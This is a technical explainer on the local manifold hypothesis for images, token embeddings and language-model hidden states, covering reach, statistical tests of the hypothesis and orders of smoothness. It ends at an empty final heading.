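# The local manifold hypothesis for data representations: what it assumes and how it is tested

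## What the local manifold hypothesis says

The manifold hypothesis is the common assumption in machine learning that data that take thousands of numbers to write down, such as photographs or the internal vectors of a language model, lie close to a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions. The local manifold hypothesis is the weaker assumption that each small region of the data lies close to such a surface, whether or not these surfaces join into one. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often rely on the weaker version because they need only a smooth patch to describe the directions in which data vary at a point, or how sharply the data curve there.

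### Photographs of a turning object

COIL-20 is a standard set of photographs of 20 objects, each turning on a stand. According to *Unsupervised Functional Data Analysis via Nonlinear Dimension Reduction* (2020), it has 72 pictures per object, one every 5 degrees, each 128 by 128 pixels. Each picture is therefore a point in a space with 16,384 coordinates, one per pixel. Almost every point in that space looks like static. Only the angle changes from one photograph of an object to the next, so the object's 72 points lie along a curve. The curve is closed because the object ends where it began, so the photograph at 355 degrees should be about as far from the one at 0 degrees as the one at 5 degrees is.

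The set of photographs of the object at every angle is a manifold, which is a set that looks like flat space of a fixed dimension near each of its points. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, define this precisely using charts. A chart is a continuous map, with a continuous inverse, from a neighbourhood of a point to n-dimensional flat space, and a set is an n-dimensional manifold if every point has such a chart. On the turntable curve, the angle serves as a chart, since the photographs between 10 and 50 degrees correspond one to one to the numbers between 10 and 50. The whole loop needs at least two overlapping charts because 0 and 360 degrees give the same photograph.

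A figure of eight is not a manifold, because near its crossing it looks like an X, and no chart can straighten an X into a line. Crossings can also come from the way someone draws the data. *Transport based embeddings with topological guarantees* (2026) describes a course experiment that reduced COIL photographs to three dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest spread. In three dimensions, the single loop produced by the turntable crossed itself, and a method for counting loops then found two.

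To find the curve's direction at 40 degrees, one can subtract the 35-degree photograph from the 45-degree one and divide by the 10 degrees between them. This gives a rate of change for every pixel, which is a direction in the space of pictures. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, compute directions this way on much finer grids, as (u(θ + h) − u(θ − h)) / 2h, where u(θ) is the picture at angle θ and h is a small step; the error shrinks with the square of h. The line through the 40-degree photograph in that direction is the tangent space, the flat space that best matches the manifold at that point. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, define the tangent space of a k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional space as the k-dimensional space parallel to the manifold at the point, and the normal space as the d −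 k dimensions at right angles to it. The turntable curve has one tangent dimension and 16,383 normal ones. Brightening a single pixel moves off the curve, because the camera would not take the resulting picture at any angle.

The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary near a point. Here it is 1, while the ambient dimension (the number of coordinates) is 16,384. *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects* (2025) illustrates that turning the object about a second axis as well produces a looping surface instead of a looping curve. The intrinsic dimension then rises to 2. Koulakis and Seibold added changes of scale and rotations of the picture itself to COIL-20, giving an intrinsic dimension of 3. The count depends on how the pictures change, not on how many controls the photographer has. For example, a perfectly plain vase looks the same from every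 side, so turning it would give one point and an intrinsic dimension of 0.

### Raw inputs, token embeddings and hidden states

Researchers apply the hypothesis to three kinds of data. Raw inputs, such as the COIL photographs, are the easiest case. The cause of the variation is often known, and researchers can check whether the curve continues between 0 and 5 degrees by turning the object 2.5 degrees and taking another picture.

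The hypothesis is harder to apply to token embeddings. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores one fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. The space that holds a model's vectors is its representation space, and its number of dimensions is the model's width, for example 768 or 4,096. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describes the table of embeddings as a finite set of N points. There is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog" for a researcher to collect. Taken strictly, a finite set of points is a manifold of dimension 0, so the hypothesis has to be about some surface that the points lie near, as if the table were a sample from it.

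Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, propose one way to sample a token's embedding repeatedly. They treat the embedding as a draw from a distribution, which they observe by following the vector through successive saved copies of the model during training, after the early phase in which it moves furthest. This yields a cloud of points for each token that shows how its vector varied during training, but doesn't establish whether the embeddings of different tokens lie along a common surface.

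Hidden states are the vectors that a model computes as it processes text, one for each token at each layer. A token's hidden state depends on its context. The word "bank" has a single embedding, but its hidden state in a sentence about rivers differs from its hidden state in a sentence about loans, and both change from layer to layer. A text of 1,000 tokens passing through 32 layers produces 32,000 hidden states. Mabrok defines the full set at a layer as every hidden state that any finite sequence of tokens can produce there. This set has no upper limit in size, so researchers can always draw more samples from it, unlike from the embedding table. Mackey and colleagues call the part of the space where hidden states actually occur the "activation manifold", although a test of the hypothesis has to establish whether it is a manifold.

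Evidence about one kind of data may not apply to another, and researchers disagree about how far a finding on token embeddings extends. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the embedding tables of four language models and rejected the hypothesis in all four. Mabrok accepts this finding but considers it compatible with smooth hidden states, because the model's layers transform the embeddings and may organise them into a manifold. Robinson and colleagues argue that reading more context does not permanently fix the problem. If the token embeddings do not form a manifold but sequences of some length do, then sequences one token longer do not. They caution that this argument applies to sequences whose tokens are embedded one at a time, not to the vector a model computes for a whole sequence. The embedding table therefore cannot settle whether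 hidden states form a manifold, and hidden states need to be tested separately.

### The global claim and the local one

The classical, global hypothesis is that the data as a whole concentrate near one differentiable manifold of low intrinsic dimension. Mabrok proposes a strong version for hidden states, in which all the hidden states a model can produce at any one layer lie on a single smooth, bounded, connected manifold whose dimension is much smaller than the model's width.

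Even for COIL-20, a single, connected manifold is a strong assumption. The twenty objects give twenty separate loops, so Koulakis and Seibold model the dataset as a union of manifolds, one per object. A connected manifold containing all twenty loops would need at least two dimensions and would include bridges between objects on which no photograph lies. Around any one photograph, however, the manifold is still just a short stretch of curve.

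Bernas and colleagues adopt a local claim of this kind for language models. They study anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to cluster in a narrow cone, and explain it by the way training strengthens tangent directions. This explanation requires tangent spaces, so they assume that in every sufficiently small "semantic neighborhood" of the data "there exists a C³ manifold that approximates the data". C³ means that the functions describing the manifold have continuous derivatives up to third order.

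They give three reasons for not making the global claim. The main one is that Robinson and colleagues found that the dimension near a token varies a great deal across the vocabulary, whereas a single connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. The second is that statistics computed over the whole vocabulary, such as a PCA of all the embeddings, can hide what happens around particular tokens. The third is that they don't need the global claim, since their derivations expand the manifold around one reference point and hold only close to it. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), a study of training methods for language models, takes a similar position after its own review of the literature. It grants that strict manifold assumptions may fail globally, but treats the local organisation of the vectors as real enough to use.

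The local claim is weaker than the global one in two ways. First, different neighbourhoods may have different dimensions, so the data near one token might vary in 10 directions and the data near another in 50. Second, each neighbourhood has its own approximating surface, and two surfaces need not agree where their neighbourhoods overlap. If the surfaces did agree exactly, and all had the same dimension, the local claim would nearly amount to the global one, because a manifold is itself defined in terms of neighbourhoods.

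Bernas and colleagues weaken the claim further. They allow the data in a neighbourhood to lie near a union of a few manifolds, or near a stratified family, which is a set of manifold pieces that may meet and may differ in dimension. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute. But where two manifolds cross, the data have no single tangent space, so anyone doing a calculation that relies on one has to choose which manifold to use.

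The evidence that prompted the move from the global claim to the local one still bears on the local hypothesis, because the test that Robinson and colleagues devised is also local. It examines the neighbourhood of one token at a time, and a rejection means that this neighbourhood either contains a point where the set is not a manifold or bends very sharply. The local hypothesis is compatible with variation in dimension from token to token, but an irregularity inside a neighbourhood may contradict it, depending on whether a smaller neighbourhood would avoid the irregularity.

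### Two meanings of "local"

*Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (Freeborn, 2024), a work in the philosophy of science, uses "local manifold hypothesis" for a different claim, that one given dataset lies near a low-dimensional manifold. Freeborn's "global" hypothesis is that many real-world datasets have this property. Bernas and colleagues would call Freeborn's local hypothesis global, because it describes one manifold for the whole dataset. From here on, "local" means "near one point" and "global" means "for the whole dataset".

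Freeborn notes a third usage, for algorithms. A local method of manifold learning places each point using its neighbours, while a global method compares the positions of all the points. The choice of method does not imply that either hypothesis is true. For example, locally linear embedding is a local method that rebuilds each point from its nearest neighbours, but the textbook example of its success is unrolling a spiral sheet, which is a single manifold.

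### The parts that need testing

Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein warn that machine learning researchers use the word "manifold" loosely, for data that may not be smooth, locally flat or even of constant dimension. The sentence from Bernas and colleagues is more exact than most, but anyone testing it still has to define several of its terms.

The phrase "sufficiently small" does not specify a size. One can always look closer at a true curve, but a shrinking neighbourhood in an embedding table soon contains only one token, which leaves no structure to examine. The same radius also does not suit every token. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 model families, Bernas and colleagues found that common tokens stayed closer to their average position during training than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. The word "semantic" leaves open what counts as near. In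 their main experiments, a neighbourhood is the set of activations that one chosen token produces at one layer, pooled over early saved copies of the model. This groups vectors by token rather than by distance. The experiments also test hidden states more often than embeddings, although the paper first states the hypothesis for embeddings.

The hypothesis needs to specify a tolerance for "approximates". Freeborn points out that a one-dimensional curve can pass through every point of any dataset if it can bend without limit, so a perfect fit alone does not show that the hypothesis holds. Freeborn's formal version, adapted from earlier mathematical work, therefore sets a maximum average distance between the data and the manifold, a maximum volume for the manifold, and a minimum reach. The minimum reach rules out tight bends and places where the manifold nearly touches itself.

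Smoothness is an idealisation even for photographs of an object on a turntable. Koulakis and Seibold assume C³ smoothness (three continuous derivatives) when they estimate reach and volume, but they caution that very fine rotation steps at a fixed image resolution introduce artefacts from the pixel grid. There is even less reason to assume this degree of smoothness for word vectors.

Most of what the hypothesis claims is that the manifold has low dimension. Without that requirement, the quoted sentence would be trivially true, because the entire representation space is itself a smooth manifold, of dimension 768 or 4,096. Bernas and colleagues specify a low-dimensional manifold when they introduce the idea, but they don't say how low the dimension must be. Small samples make the problem worse, because any 20 points lie exactly in a flat space of 19 dimensions or fewer. A neighbourhood of 20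 points in a 4,096-dimensional space will therefore look low-dimensional whether or not the data's true local dimension is low.

The last term is "every". Read literally, it means that a single neighbourhood that is not a manifold refutes the hypothesis, and Robinson and colleagues report many tokens at which their test rejects. A weaker reading would require only that most neighbourhoods be smooth. Those neighbourhoods are hard to count with this test because, as Robinson and colleagues stress, a failure to reject is not evidence that the neighbourhood is a manifold.

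## What makes the claim testable: scale, error and limits on bending

Without further conditions, no finite dataset could refute the hypothesis. As Freeborn pointed out, a curve that may bend without limit can pass through every point of any such dataset. One can build this curve by joining the points in any order, then smoothing the corners so that it still passes through every point. In three or more dimensions, a small detour removes any crossing. The result is a smooth one-dimensional manifold at distance zero from all the data, whether the points are the embeddings of 50,000 tokens or random numbers. The same construction works inside any neighbourhood, so the local claim is no easier to refute than the global one.

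### Any set of distances fits on a surface

A curve drawn this way ignores the distances between points, so two close neighbours in the data may end up at opposite ends of it. Liu, Li and Li (2026), in *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds*, proved that a two-dimensional manifold can always preserve the distances almost exactly. For any finite set of points with given distances between them, and any error ε above zero, there is a smooth closed surface in ordinary three-dimensional space with one place on it for each point. The distance along the surface between any two places is at least the original distance and at most 1 + ε times as large.

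The small error is unavoidable because a smooth surface cannot reproduce some sets of distances exactly. Suppose three points each lie at distance 1 from a fourth, and at distance 2 from one another. The shortest path between any two of the three then runs through the fourth. A shortest path on a smooth surface cannot turn a corner, so every two of the three paths leaving the fourth point would have to point in opposite directions, which is impossible.

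To build the surface, Liu and colleagues treat the data as a graph in which an edge joins every pair of points, and each edge's length is the distance between its two points. They place the points on the curve (t, t², t³), where no four points share a plane, so the straight edges never cross. They shrink the drawing until every edge is shorter than its assigned length, then add a fine wiggle to the middle of each edge to bring it to that length plus a small surplus. Finally, they thicken the edges into thin tubes and keep only the outer skin, which is the surface. The surplus makes up for the length lost at the junctions and on the inner side of each bend.

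Every independent loop in the graph becomes a handle, like the hole in a doughnut, so n points need (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 handles. Four points need 3 handles, and the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would need about 1.26 billion.

The theorem shows that "smooth" and "low-dimensional" together put almost no restriction on a finite set of distances. It does not show that a model's vectors lie near a two-dimensional surface in the representation space. The theorem's surface sits in a different space, and the original distances match distances along that surface, not straight-line distances. The surface also depends on the data, and adding one token would require a new surface with tens of thousands of extra handles. Liu and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis needs further conditions, such as limits on volume and bending. Such conditions can exclude their surface because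 its tubes have to be very thin compared with the distances between the points.

### A literal reading gives dimension zero

Taking the data literally causes the opposite problem, because the data then have dimension zero. This holds for an embedding table because it is a finite set of points. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) mainly argues that common estimators do not track the true dimension of a network's representations, but it also extends the zero-dimension result to hidden states. There are infinitely many possible prompts, but each is a finite string from a finite vocabulary, so they can all be listed in order. The hidden states they produce can then be listed too, and any set that can be listed this way has dimension zero.

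Their proof uses the pointwise dimension, which compares the probability μ of finding data within a radius r of a point x with the radius itself:

dimension at x = the limit of log μ(ball of radius r around x) / log r, as r shrinks to 0.

If the data spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the probability shrinks like r to the power d, and the ratio approaches d. But if the vector x itself has positive probability c, every ball around it has probability at least c. The numerator then stays bounded while the denominator grows without limit, so the ratio goes to zero.

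Schulte and Rügamer treat images differently from tokens. One can imagine a smooth change from one picture to another, and they regard the rounding of pixel values as a technical approximation to a continuous scene, whereas nothing meaningful lies between two tokens. A computer can also store only finitely many different photographs, so this distinction depends on what the numbers represent.

A dimension of zero in this sense has little to do with measurable distances. The fractions between 0 and 1 can also be listed one by one, so they have dimension zero, but no measurement of finite precision could distinguish them from a solid line.

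A usable version of the hypothesis therefore has to claim that, between a smallest and a largest distance from a point, the data stay within a stated error of a surface with a stated dimension and a stated limit on bending. The photographs of a turning object show why both distance limits matter. At distances smaller than the gap between neighbouring photographs, each picture is an isolated point. At the distance across the whole loop, the data no longer resemble a line. Camera noise would raise the lower limit further, because it moves each picture slightly in all 16,384 directions, so at the scale of the noise the data would seem to vary in every direction.

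### Reach

The standard limit on bending is the reach. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, define it as the largest number τ such that every point less than τ away from the manifold has a single nearest point on it.

Koulakis and Seibold use the term medial axis for the set of points with more than one nearest point on the manifold. The reach is the distance from the manifold to its medial axis. For a circle of radius R, the medial axis is the centre, which is equally far from every point of the circle, so the reach is R. For two flat, parallel sheets a distance h apart, the medial axis is the plane midway between them, where each point has a nearest point on both sheets. The reach is therefore h/2, even though neither sheet bends.

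These examples cover both causes of a small reach. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017) proves that a reach of τ comes either from a bottleneck, where two parts of the manifold face each other a distance 2τ apart, or from a place where the manifold curves as tightly as a circle of radius τ. A small enough neighbourhood removes a bottleneck because it contains only one of the two parts. It does not remove a tight bend at the point itself, although the bend looks flatter from close up. At the crossing of a figure of eight, points with two nearest points on the curve lie arbitrarily close to it, so the reach is zero. Requiring any positive reach therefore excludes crossings and sharp corners.

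Reach also determines how small a "sufficiently small" neighbourhood must be. A formula that Fefferman and colleagues take from Herbert Federer implies that, on a manifold of reach τ, a point at distance r from a given point lies at most r²/(2τ) from the tangent space there. A circle attains this limit. In a neighbourhood of radius τ/10, the manifold therefore departs from the tangent space at the centre by at most 5% of the distance from the centre. For a radius of τ/2, the figure is at most 25%.

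Robinson and colleagues warn that the reach of real data is hard to estimate accurately from samples, and theoretical results support this. *Estimating the reach of a manifold via its convexity defect function* (2020) proves that for d-dimensional manifolds with k continuous derivatives, no method can make the worst-case error shrink faster than n^(−(k−2)/d), where n is the number of points. With three derivatives, as Bernas and colleagues assume, halving the error takes at least about twice as many points for a curve and about a million times as many for a 20-dimensional manifold. The corresponding limit for bottlenecks is n^(−k/d), so halving the error in 20 dimensions could take only about 100 times as many points. *Optimal Reach Estimation and Metric Learning* (Aamari, Berenfeld and Levrard, 2022) also finds that the achievable rate depends on whether curvature or a bottleneck determines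 the reach.

Koulakis and Seibold make their own data, a set of finely spaced pictures from which they compute tangent directions, reach and curvature. They can then check theoretical bounds on manifold fitting against the reach and curvature they computed. A researcher studying an embedding table instead has to choose a minimum reach as part of the hypothesis or accept a rough estimate.

Setting a minimum reach makes it possible to determine a manifold's dimension from data. *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (2016) finds that identifying the dimension from noise-free samples becomes rapidly easier as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the reach.

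### The test of Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan

Fefferman and colleagues turned these conditions into a formal test. The user scales the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1 and chooses a dimension d, a maximum volume V, a minimum reach τ, an error ε and an acceptable probability δ of a wrong answer. The candidates are all the d-dimensional manifolds inside the ball that have no edges, have two continuous derivatives, and stay within the limits on volume and reach. The volume limit prevents a manifold from folding back and forth until it passes near every point.

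The measure of fit is the mean squared distance from a randomly drawn data point to the manifold. It penalises data far from the manifold but not parts of the manifold far from any data. A small patch of data can therefore fit a larger closed surface while covering only part of it, so one could in principle apply the test to a single neighbourhood.

The test does not give a plain yes or no. It reports which of two statements is true, and at least one of them always is:

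- A manifold exists with volume at most CV, reach at least τ/C and mean squared distance at most Cε.
- No manifold exists with volume at most V/C, reach at least Cτ and mean squared distance at most ε/C.

The constant C depends only on d. Suppose C is 2 and the user asks for a volume of 10, a reach of 0.1 and an error of 0.01. A positive answer means that some manifold with volume at most 20 and reach at least 0.05 fits the data to within 0.02. A negative answer means that no manifold with volume at most 5 and reach at least 0.2 fits the data to within 0.005. Both statements may be true for data that fit a manifold between these limits, and then either answer is correct.

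The size of C therefore determines what a verdict means. An edgeless manifold of one or more dimensions inside a ball of radius 1 cannot have a reach above 1, because at its point farthest from the centre it must curve at least as tightly as the ball's surface. If C were 20 in the example, the second statement would concern manifolds of reach 2 or more. No such manifold fits in the ball, so the statement would be true of any data.

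The number of samples that guarantees a correct answer does not depend on the ambient dimension, which is the test's main attraction for data with thousands of coordinates. It is of the order of

(N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε², where N = V (1/τᵈ + 1/(ετ)^(d/2)).

The term V/τᵈ is roughly the number of patches of width τ needed to cover the manifold, which grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. With a volume of 1, a reach of 0.1 and an error of 0.01, N is 1,100 for a two-dimensional surface, and the whole formula gives about 200 billion samples. For a 20-dimensional manifold, it gives about 3 × 10⁴¹. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary. They cover the worst case because Fefferman and colleagues assume nothing about how the data arose.

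The computation is even more demanding. The algorithm arranges small cylinders along a path that a manifold could follow, finds the smooth piece of surface in each cylinder that best fits the data there, and checks how well the joined pieces fit. Most of the computation comes from repeating these steps for a vast number of possible cylinder arrangements. The number of arithmetic operations is exponential in the product of the sample size and V/τᵈ.

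No one could run this test on an embedding table. Robinson and colleagues raise a more basic problem, that the paper omits the values of "key constants". Without them, a user can neither work out the required sample size nor interpret the result. Even with the constants, the test's requirements would still grow exponentially. The lasting contribution of Fefferman and colleagues is stating the hypothesis in a form that data could refute and proving that a finite sample is enough to test it.

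Testing is much easier when the possible manifolds come from a known formula. Shapiro, Xie and Zhang (2019), in *Goodness-of-fit tests on manifolds*, assume that an observation with m coordinates is a point on such a manifold plus a little Gaussian noise. They measure the squared distance from the observation to the closest point on the manifold, scaled by the noise. If the model is right, this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − r degrees of freedom, where r is the manifold's dimension, so a very large value is evidence against the model. The test works for problems where the formula can be written down, such as finding the rank of a partly observed matrix, but nobody has such a formula for the vectors of a language model.

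### Polynomials in place of reach

Another approach replaces the limits on volume and reach with a limit on algebraic complexity. An algebraic variety is the set of points at which one or more polynomials equal zero. The circle x² + y² = 1 is a variety of degree 2, and so is the cross xy = 0, which is not a manifold. In *Testing the variety hypothesis*, Lerario, Roos Hoefgeest and colleagues (2025) ask whether data lie near a variety of a given dimension and limited degree. Limiting the degree also limits the number of separate pieces and the total volume, so the variety cannot bend freely to pass through every data point. It may still have crossings and other singularities.

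Reach would be the wrong restriction here, because even smooth varieties of low degree can have a reach close to zero. The curve xy = 0.0001 is smooth and has degree 2, but its two branches pass so close together near the origin that its reach is about 0.014.

Their test also distinguishes two overlapping cases. In the first, some variety of up to twice the chosen degree has a mean squared distance below 1.5ε. In the second, every variety of up to the chosen degree has a mean squared distance above 0.5ε. The required sample grows only slightly faster than 1/ε², so halving the error takes a little over 4 times as many samples. Under the formula of Fefferman and colleagues, halving the error for a 20-dimensional manifold would take more than 4,000 times as many. This comparison is incomplete because the constants in the newer formula depend on the ambient dimension, the variety's dimension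 and the degree in a way that Lerario and colleagues do not specify. They prove that an algorithm for the test exists but do not build one.

*Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (Tamai, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm, but only for smooth varieties whose equations stay at least a set distance from any singular case. Under that restriction, the value of the polynomials at a data point gives an upper limit on the point's distance from the variety. The algorithm can therefore evaluate polynomials, which is much easier than searching for nearest points. When it finds a fit, it also returns the fitted manifold. The bound on the sample size grows with the ambient dimension raised to the power of the degree plus one. For degree 2 and a model of width 768, that factor alone is about 450 million.

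Low degree is a reasonable restriction in a small neighbourhood, because a quadratic surface approximates any C³ surface there with an error that shrinks like the cube of the radius. Passing the test of Lerario and colleagues would not confirm the local manifold hypothesis, because data shaped like a cross would also pass. Failing it would be more informative, since that would rule out both smooth surfaces and crossings of that degree.

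### How small a neighbourhood can be

These tests all need enough points within a small neighbourhood, which is hard to achieve when the intrinsic dimension is high. Suppose that n points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The share of the volume within distance r of the centre is rᵈ, so about n × rᵈ points lie that close. The point nearest the centre is typically found where this number reaches 1, at r = n^(−1/d). With 50,000 points and 20 dimensions, this distance is about 0.58, more than halfway to the edge of the data.

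A single neighbour cannot reveal a surface, so the table also gives the radius that contains 50 of the 50,000 points.

| Intrinsic dimension | Distance from the centre to the nearest point | Radius containing 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Assuming 20 dimensions is generous for GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Robinson and colleagues estimated that, at small distances, the dimension was 20 or less near only about a quarter of these tokens, and the median estimate was 389.

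Under the bound on departure from the tangent space, the reach has to be at least ten times a neighbourhood's radius for the neighbourhood to be flat to within 5%. In two dimensions, 50 points fit within a radius of 0.03, so a reach of about 0.3 is enough, and the surface may curve considerably across the dataset. In 20 dimensions, the reach would have to be about 7 times the radius of the entire cloud. A surface that flat hardly bends anywhere in the data, so the local hypothesis would differ little from the claim that all the data lie near one flat space.

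Real embeddings are spread unevenly. Where tokens form tight clusters, neighbours are closer than in the table, and a small neighbourhood may contain enough points for a test. Collecting more hidden states helps only slowly, because in 20 dimensions halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a million times as many points. Here that would be about 52 billion hidden states instead of 50,000.

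## What each order of smoothness adds

A minimum reach limits how tightly a manifold may bend. The order of smoothness is a separate condition on how many continuous derivatives the functions describing the manifold must have. Bernas and colleagues assume three (C³) but give no numerical limit on the bending.

### One curve for each order

The curves y = xᵐ for x ≥ 0 and y = −xᵐ for x ≤ 0 meet at the origin, and the join gets smoother as m increases.

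| Order | Right of 0 | Left of 0 | What exists at the origin | What jumps there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C⁰ | x | −x | A chart, and so a dimension | The slope, from −1 to 1 |
| C¹ | x² | −x² | A tangent line | The curvature, from −2 to 2 |
| C² | x³ | −x³ | A curvature | The curvature's rate of change, from −6 to 6 |
| C³ | x⁴ | −x⁴ | A continuous rate of change of curvature | The fourth derivative, from −24 to 24 |

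The C⁰ curve is a V. Each of its points corresponds to one value of x, so x serves as a chart and the curve has dimension 1 even at the corner, where it has no tangent line. Continuity alone also allows much rougher curves, such as the outline of the Koch snowflake, which has corners at every scale. Its charts give it dimension 1, but the amount of curve within a distance r of a point grows roughly like r^1.26. A method that counts nearby points would therefore give a dimension of about 1.26.

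The C¹ curve has a tangent line at the origin, the horizontal axis. Its curvature, the rate at which the tangent turns per unit of length, has no single value there. But the curve never bends more tightly than a circle of radius ½, so its reach near the origin is positive. A positive reach therefore doesn't require C². C¹ alone doesn't guarantee a positive reach either, because the curve y = |x|^(3/2) has a tangent everywhere but its curvature grows without limit near zero.

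On a C² curve, the curvature exists everywhere and varies continuously, but it may vary infinitely fast, as it does at the origin on y = |x|^(5/2). On a C³ curve, the rate of change of curvature is also continuous, so it has a largest value on any closed stretch. That value limits how much the curvature can differ between the starting point and nearby points, which makes it possible to bound the error terms in an approximation.

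### The second fundamental form

A manifold of two or more dimensions can bend differently in different directions. A cylinder of radius 10, for example, bends around its axis but is straight along it. The second fundamental form (II) records the bending in every direction at a point. If a point moves across the manifold at speed 1 in a tangent direction u, as straight as the manifold allows, then II(u, u) is the acceleration at right angles to the manifold that keeps the point on it. The length of II(u, u) is the curvature in direction u, which on the cylinder is 1/10 around the axis and 0 along it. For two different directions, II(u, w) is the rate at which direction w tilts out of the original tangent space as the point moves along u.

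This gives the shape of the manifold near a reference point μ. Split the displacement from μ to a nearby point into a tangent part v and a normal part n. Then

n = ½ II(v, v) + O(‖v‖³),

where O(‖v‖³) stands for an error of at most some constant times the cube of the length of v. The first term has the same form as the distance covered under constant acceleration, ½at². On a circle of radius 10, a tangent displacement of 1 gives n ≈ ½ × 1/10 = 0.05, and the exact value is 0.0501.

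The second fundamental form has many entries in high dimensions. For a 20-dimensional manifold in a 768-dimensional space, it has 210 independent entries for each of the 748 normal directions, or 157,080 in all.

### The assumptions of Bernas and colleagues

Bernas and colleagues make three assumptions about the manifold and the data near μ, which they think of as the idealised position of a token:

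- **A1.** The manifold is compact (bounded, and containing its limit points), is C³ and has a positive reach.
- **A2.** Its second fundamental form and third derivatives are bounded near μ.
- **A3.** The density of the data depends only on the straight-line distance from μ, and decreases as that distance grows.

A2 adds little to A1. As Aamari and Levrard note in *Non-asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space and Curvature Estimation* (2017), every compact Cᵏ manifold satisfies bounds of this kind if they can be as loose as necessary. Without specific values for the bounds, no finite dataset could contradict A1 or A2, which is also the problem with the unlimited curve through all the data.

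A3 is an assumption about sampling, and it is supported only indirectly, by the finding that the vectors of common tokens move less during training than those of rare ones. This correlation was weaker in EuroBERT, a multilingual model that fills in masked words, than in Pythia and SmolLM2. It was about −0.2 in the smaller version of EuroBERT and +0.1 in the larger. Even the stronger correlations show only that some clouds of points are tighter than others, while A3 also requires a cloud to have the same density in every direction.

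The calculations start from the relation between two distances. Let r be the distance from μ to a point along the manifold, and t the straight-line distance. Then

t² = r² − κr⁴/12 + O(r⁵),

where κ = ‖II(u, u)‖² is the square of the curvature in the direction of travel. On a circle of radius 10, κ is 0.01, so for r = 1 the formula gives t² ≈ 1 − 0.01/12 ≈ 0.99917. The exact value, 400 sin²(0.05), agrees to six decimal places. The straight line is only about 0.04% shorter than the arc, so detecting this curvature from a pair of distances would take very accurate measurements.

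### Two derivatives already give the main term

For a curve, the formula does not need the third derivative. Let T(s) be the unit vector pointing along the curve at distance s from μ. The displacement from μ is the sum of many tiny steps in the directions T(s). Squaring that sum pairs every step with every other, and the product of two unit vectors is 1 minus half the squared length of their difference. This gives an exact identity:

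t² = r² − ½ ∫∫ ‖T(s) − T(s′)‖² ds ds′, with both integrals running from 0 to r.

The more the path changes direction, the shorter the straight line is compared with the path. On a C² curve, the derivative of the unit tangent T is the curvature vector, which has length √κ at μ. Let ω(r) be the largest amount by which the curvature vector changes within distance r. Then T(s) − T(s′) equals (s − s′) times the curvature vector at μ, with an error of at most ω(r) |s − s′|. The double integral of (s − s′)² is r⁴/6, which gives the term κr⁴/12. The remaining error is at most (2√κ ω(r) + ω(r)²) r⁴/12.

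Curvature on a C² curve is continuous, so ω(r) goes to zero with r and the error is o(r⁴), meaning it shrinks faster than r⁴. On a C³ curve, ω(r) is at most a constant times r, so the error is O(r⁵). The curve y = x²/2 + |x|^(5/2) is C² but not C³, and its error at the origin is about (3/7) r^4.5, which shrinks faster than r⁴ but more slowly than r⁵.

### How sampling near a centre hides curvature

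Bernas and colleagues use the expansion to work out which directions would contain more of a sample's points. Among points at the same straight-line distance t from μ, those in curved directions are farther away along the manifold. On the cylinder of radius 10, a point at t = 1 is 1.0004 away along the surface if it lies around the axis, and exactly 1 away if it lies parallel to the axis. A thin shell at a fixed distance t therefore contains slightly more of the surface in the curved direction. For a manifold of dimension k, this multiplies the share of points in a direction by about 1 + (k + 2)κt²/24, an increase of 0.17% on the cylinder at t = 1.

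They add a correction for Ricci curvature, which measures how volume on the manifold departs from that of flat space, and conclude that both effects favour curved directions. However, they give the Ricci term a positive sign, while the standard expansion has a negative one. The sign can be checked on an ordinary sphere, where the area within straight-line distance t of a point is exactly πt², as on a flat plane. The two corrections must therefore cancel, but with a positive sign they would add up. So curved directions are not always over-represented.

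Their main point does not depend on this sign. When averaged over all the samples, both corrections are multiplied by η, which is approximately the mean squared distance of the samples from μ. Samples a tenth as far from μ therefore show a hundredth of the effect. If a common token's vectors cluster tightly around their average, as A3 and the frequency data suggest, the directions in the sample give almost no information about the curvature.

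Displacement off the tangent space similarly shrinks near the centre. Since n is about ½ II(v, v), it falls with the square of the distance from the centre. On the circle of radius 10, a tangent displacement of 1 comes with a normal displacement of 0.05, and a tangent displacement of 0.1 with one of 0.0005. The variance of the tangent part scales as t², and that of the normal part as t⁴ at most. If each vector had random errors of size 0.001, noise would hide the circle's curvature within about 0.14 of the centre.

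Bernas and colleagues use the same scaling to explain anisotropy. The gradient that updates a layer's weights is an average of products between error signals and input vectors. Because the inputs vary mostly along the tangent space, they argue, so do the updates, with the normal part smaller by a factor of order t. Later inputs then depend even more on tangent directions, which reinforces the bias. They limit the argument to early training and to points near the centre. Their derivation gives an upper bound for each part of the gradient, but the ratio of these bounds does not bound the ratio of the parts, because the tangent part could be far below its bound, for example if the error signals cancelled out. The claim therefore depends more on their gradient experiments than on the derivation.

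### What a derivative is worth in data

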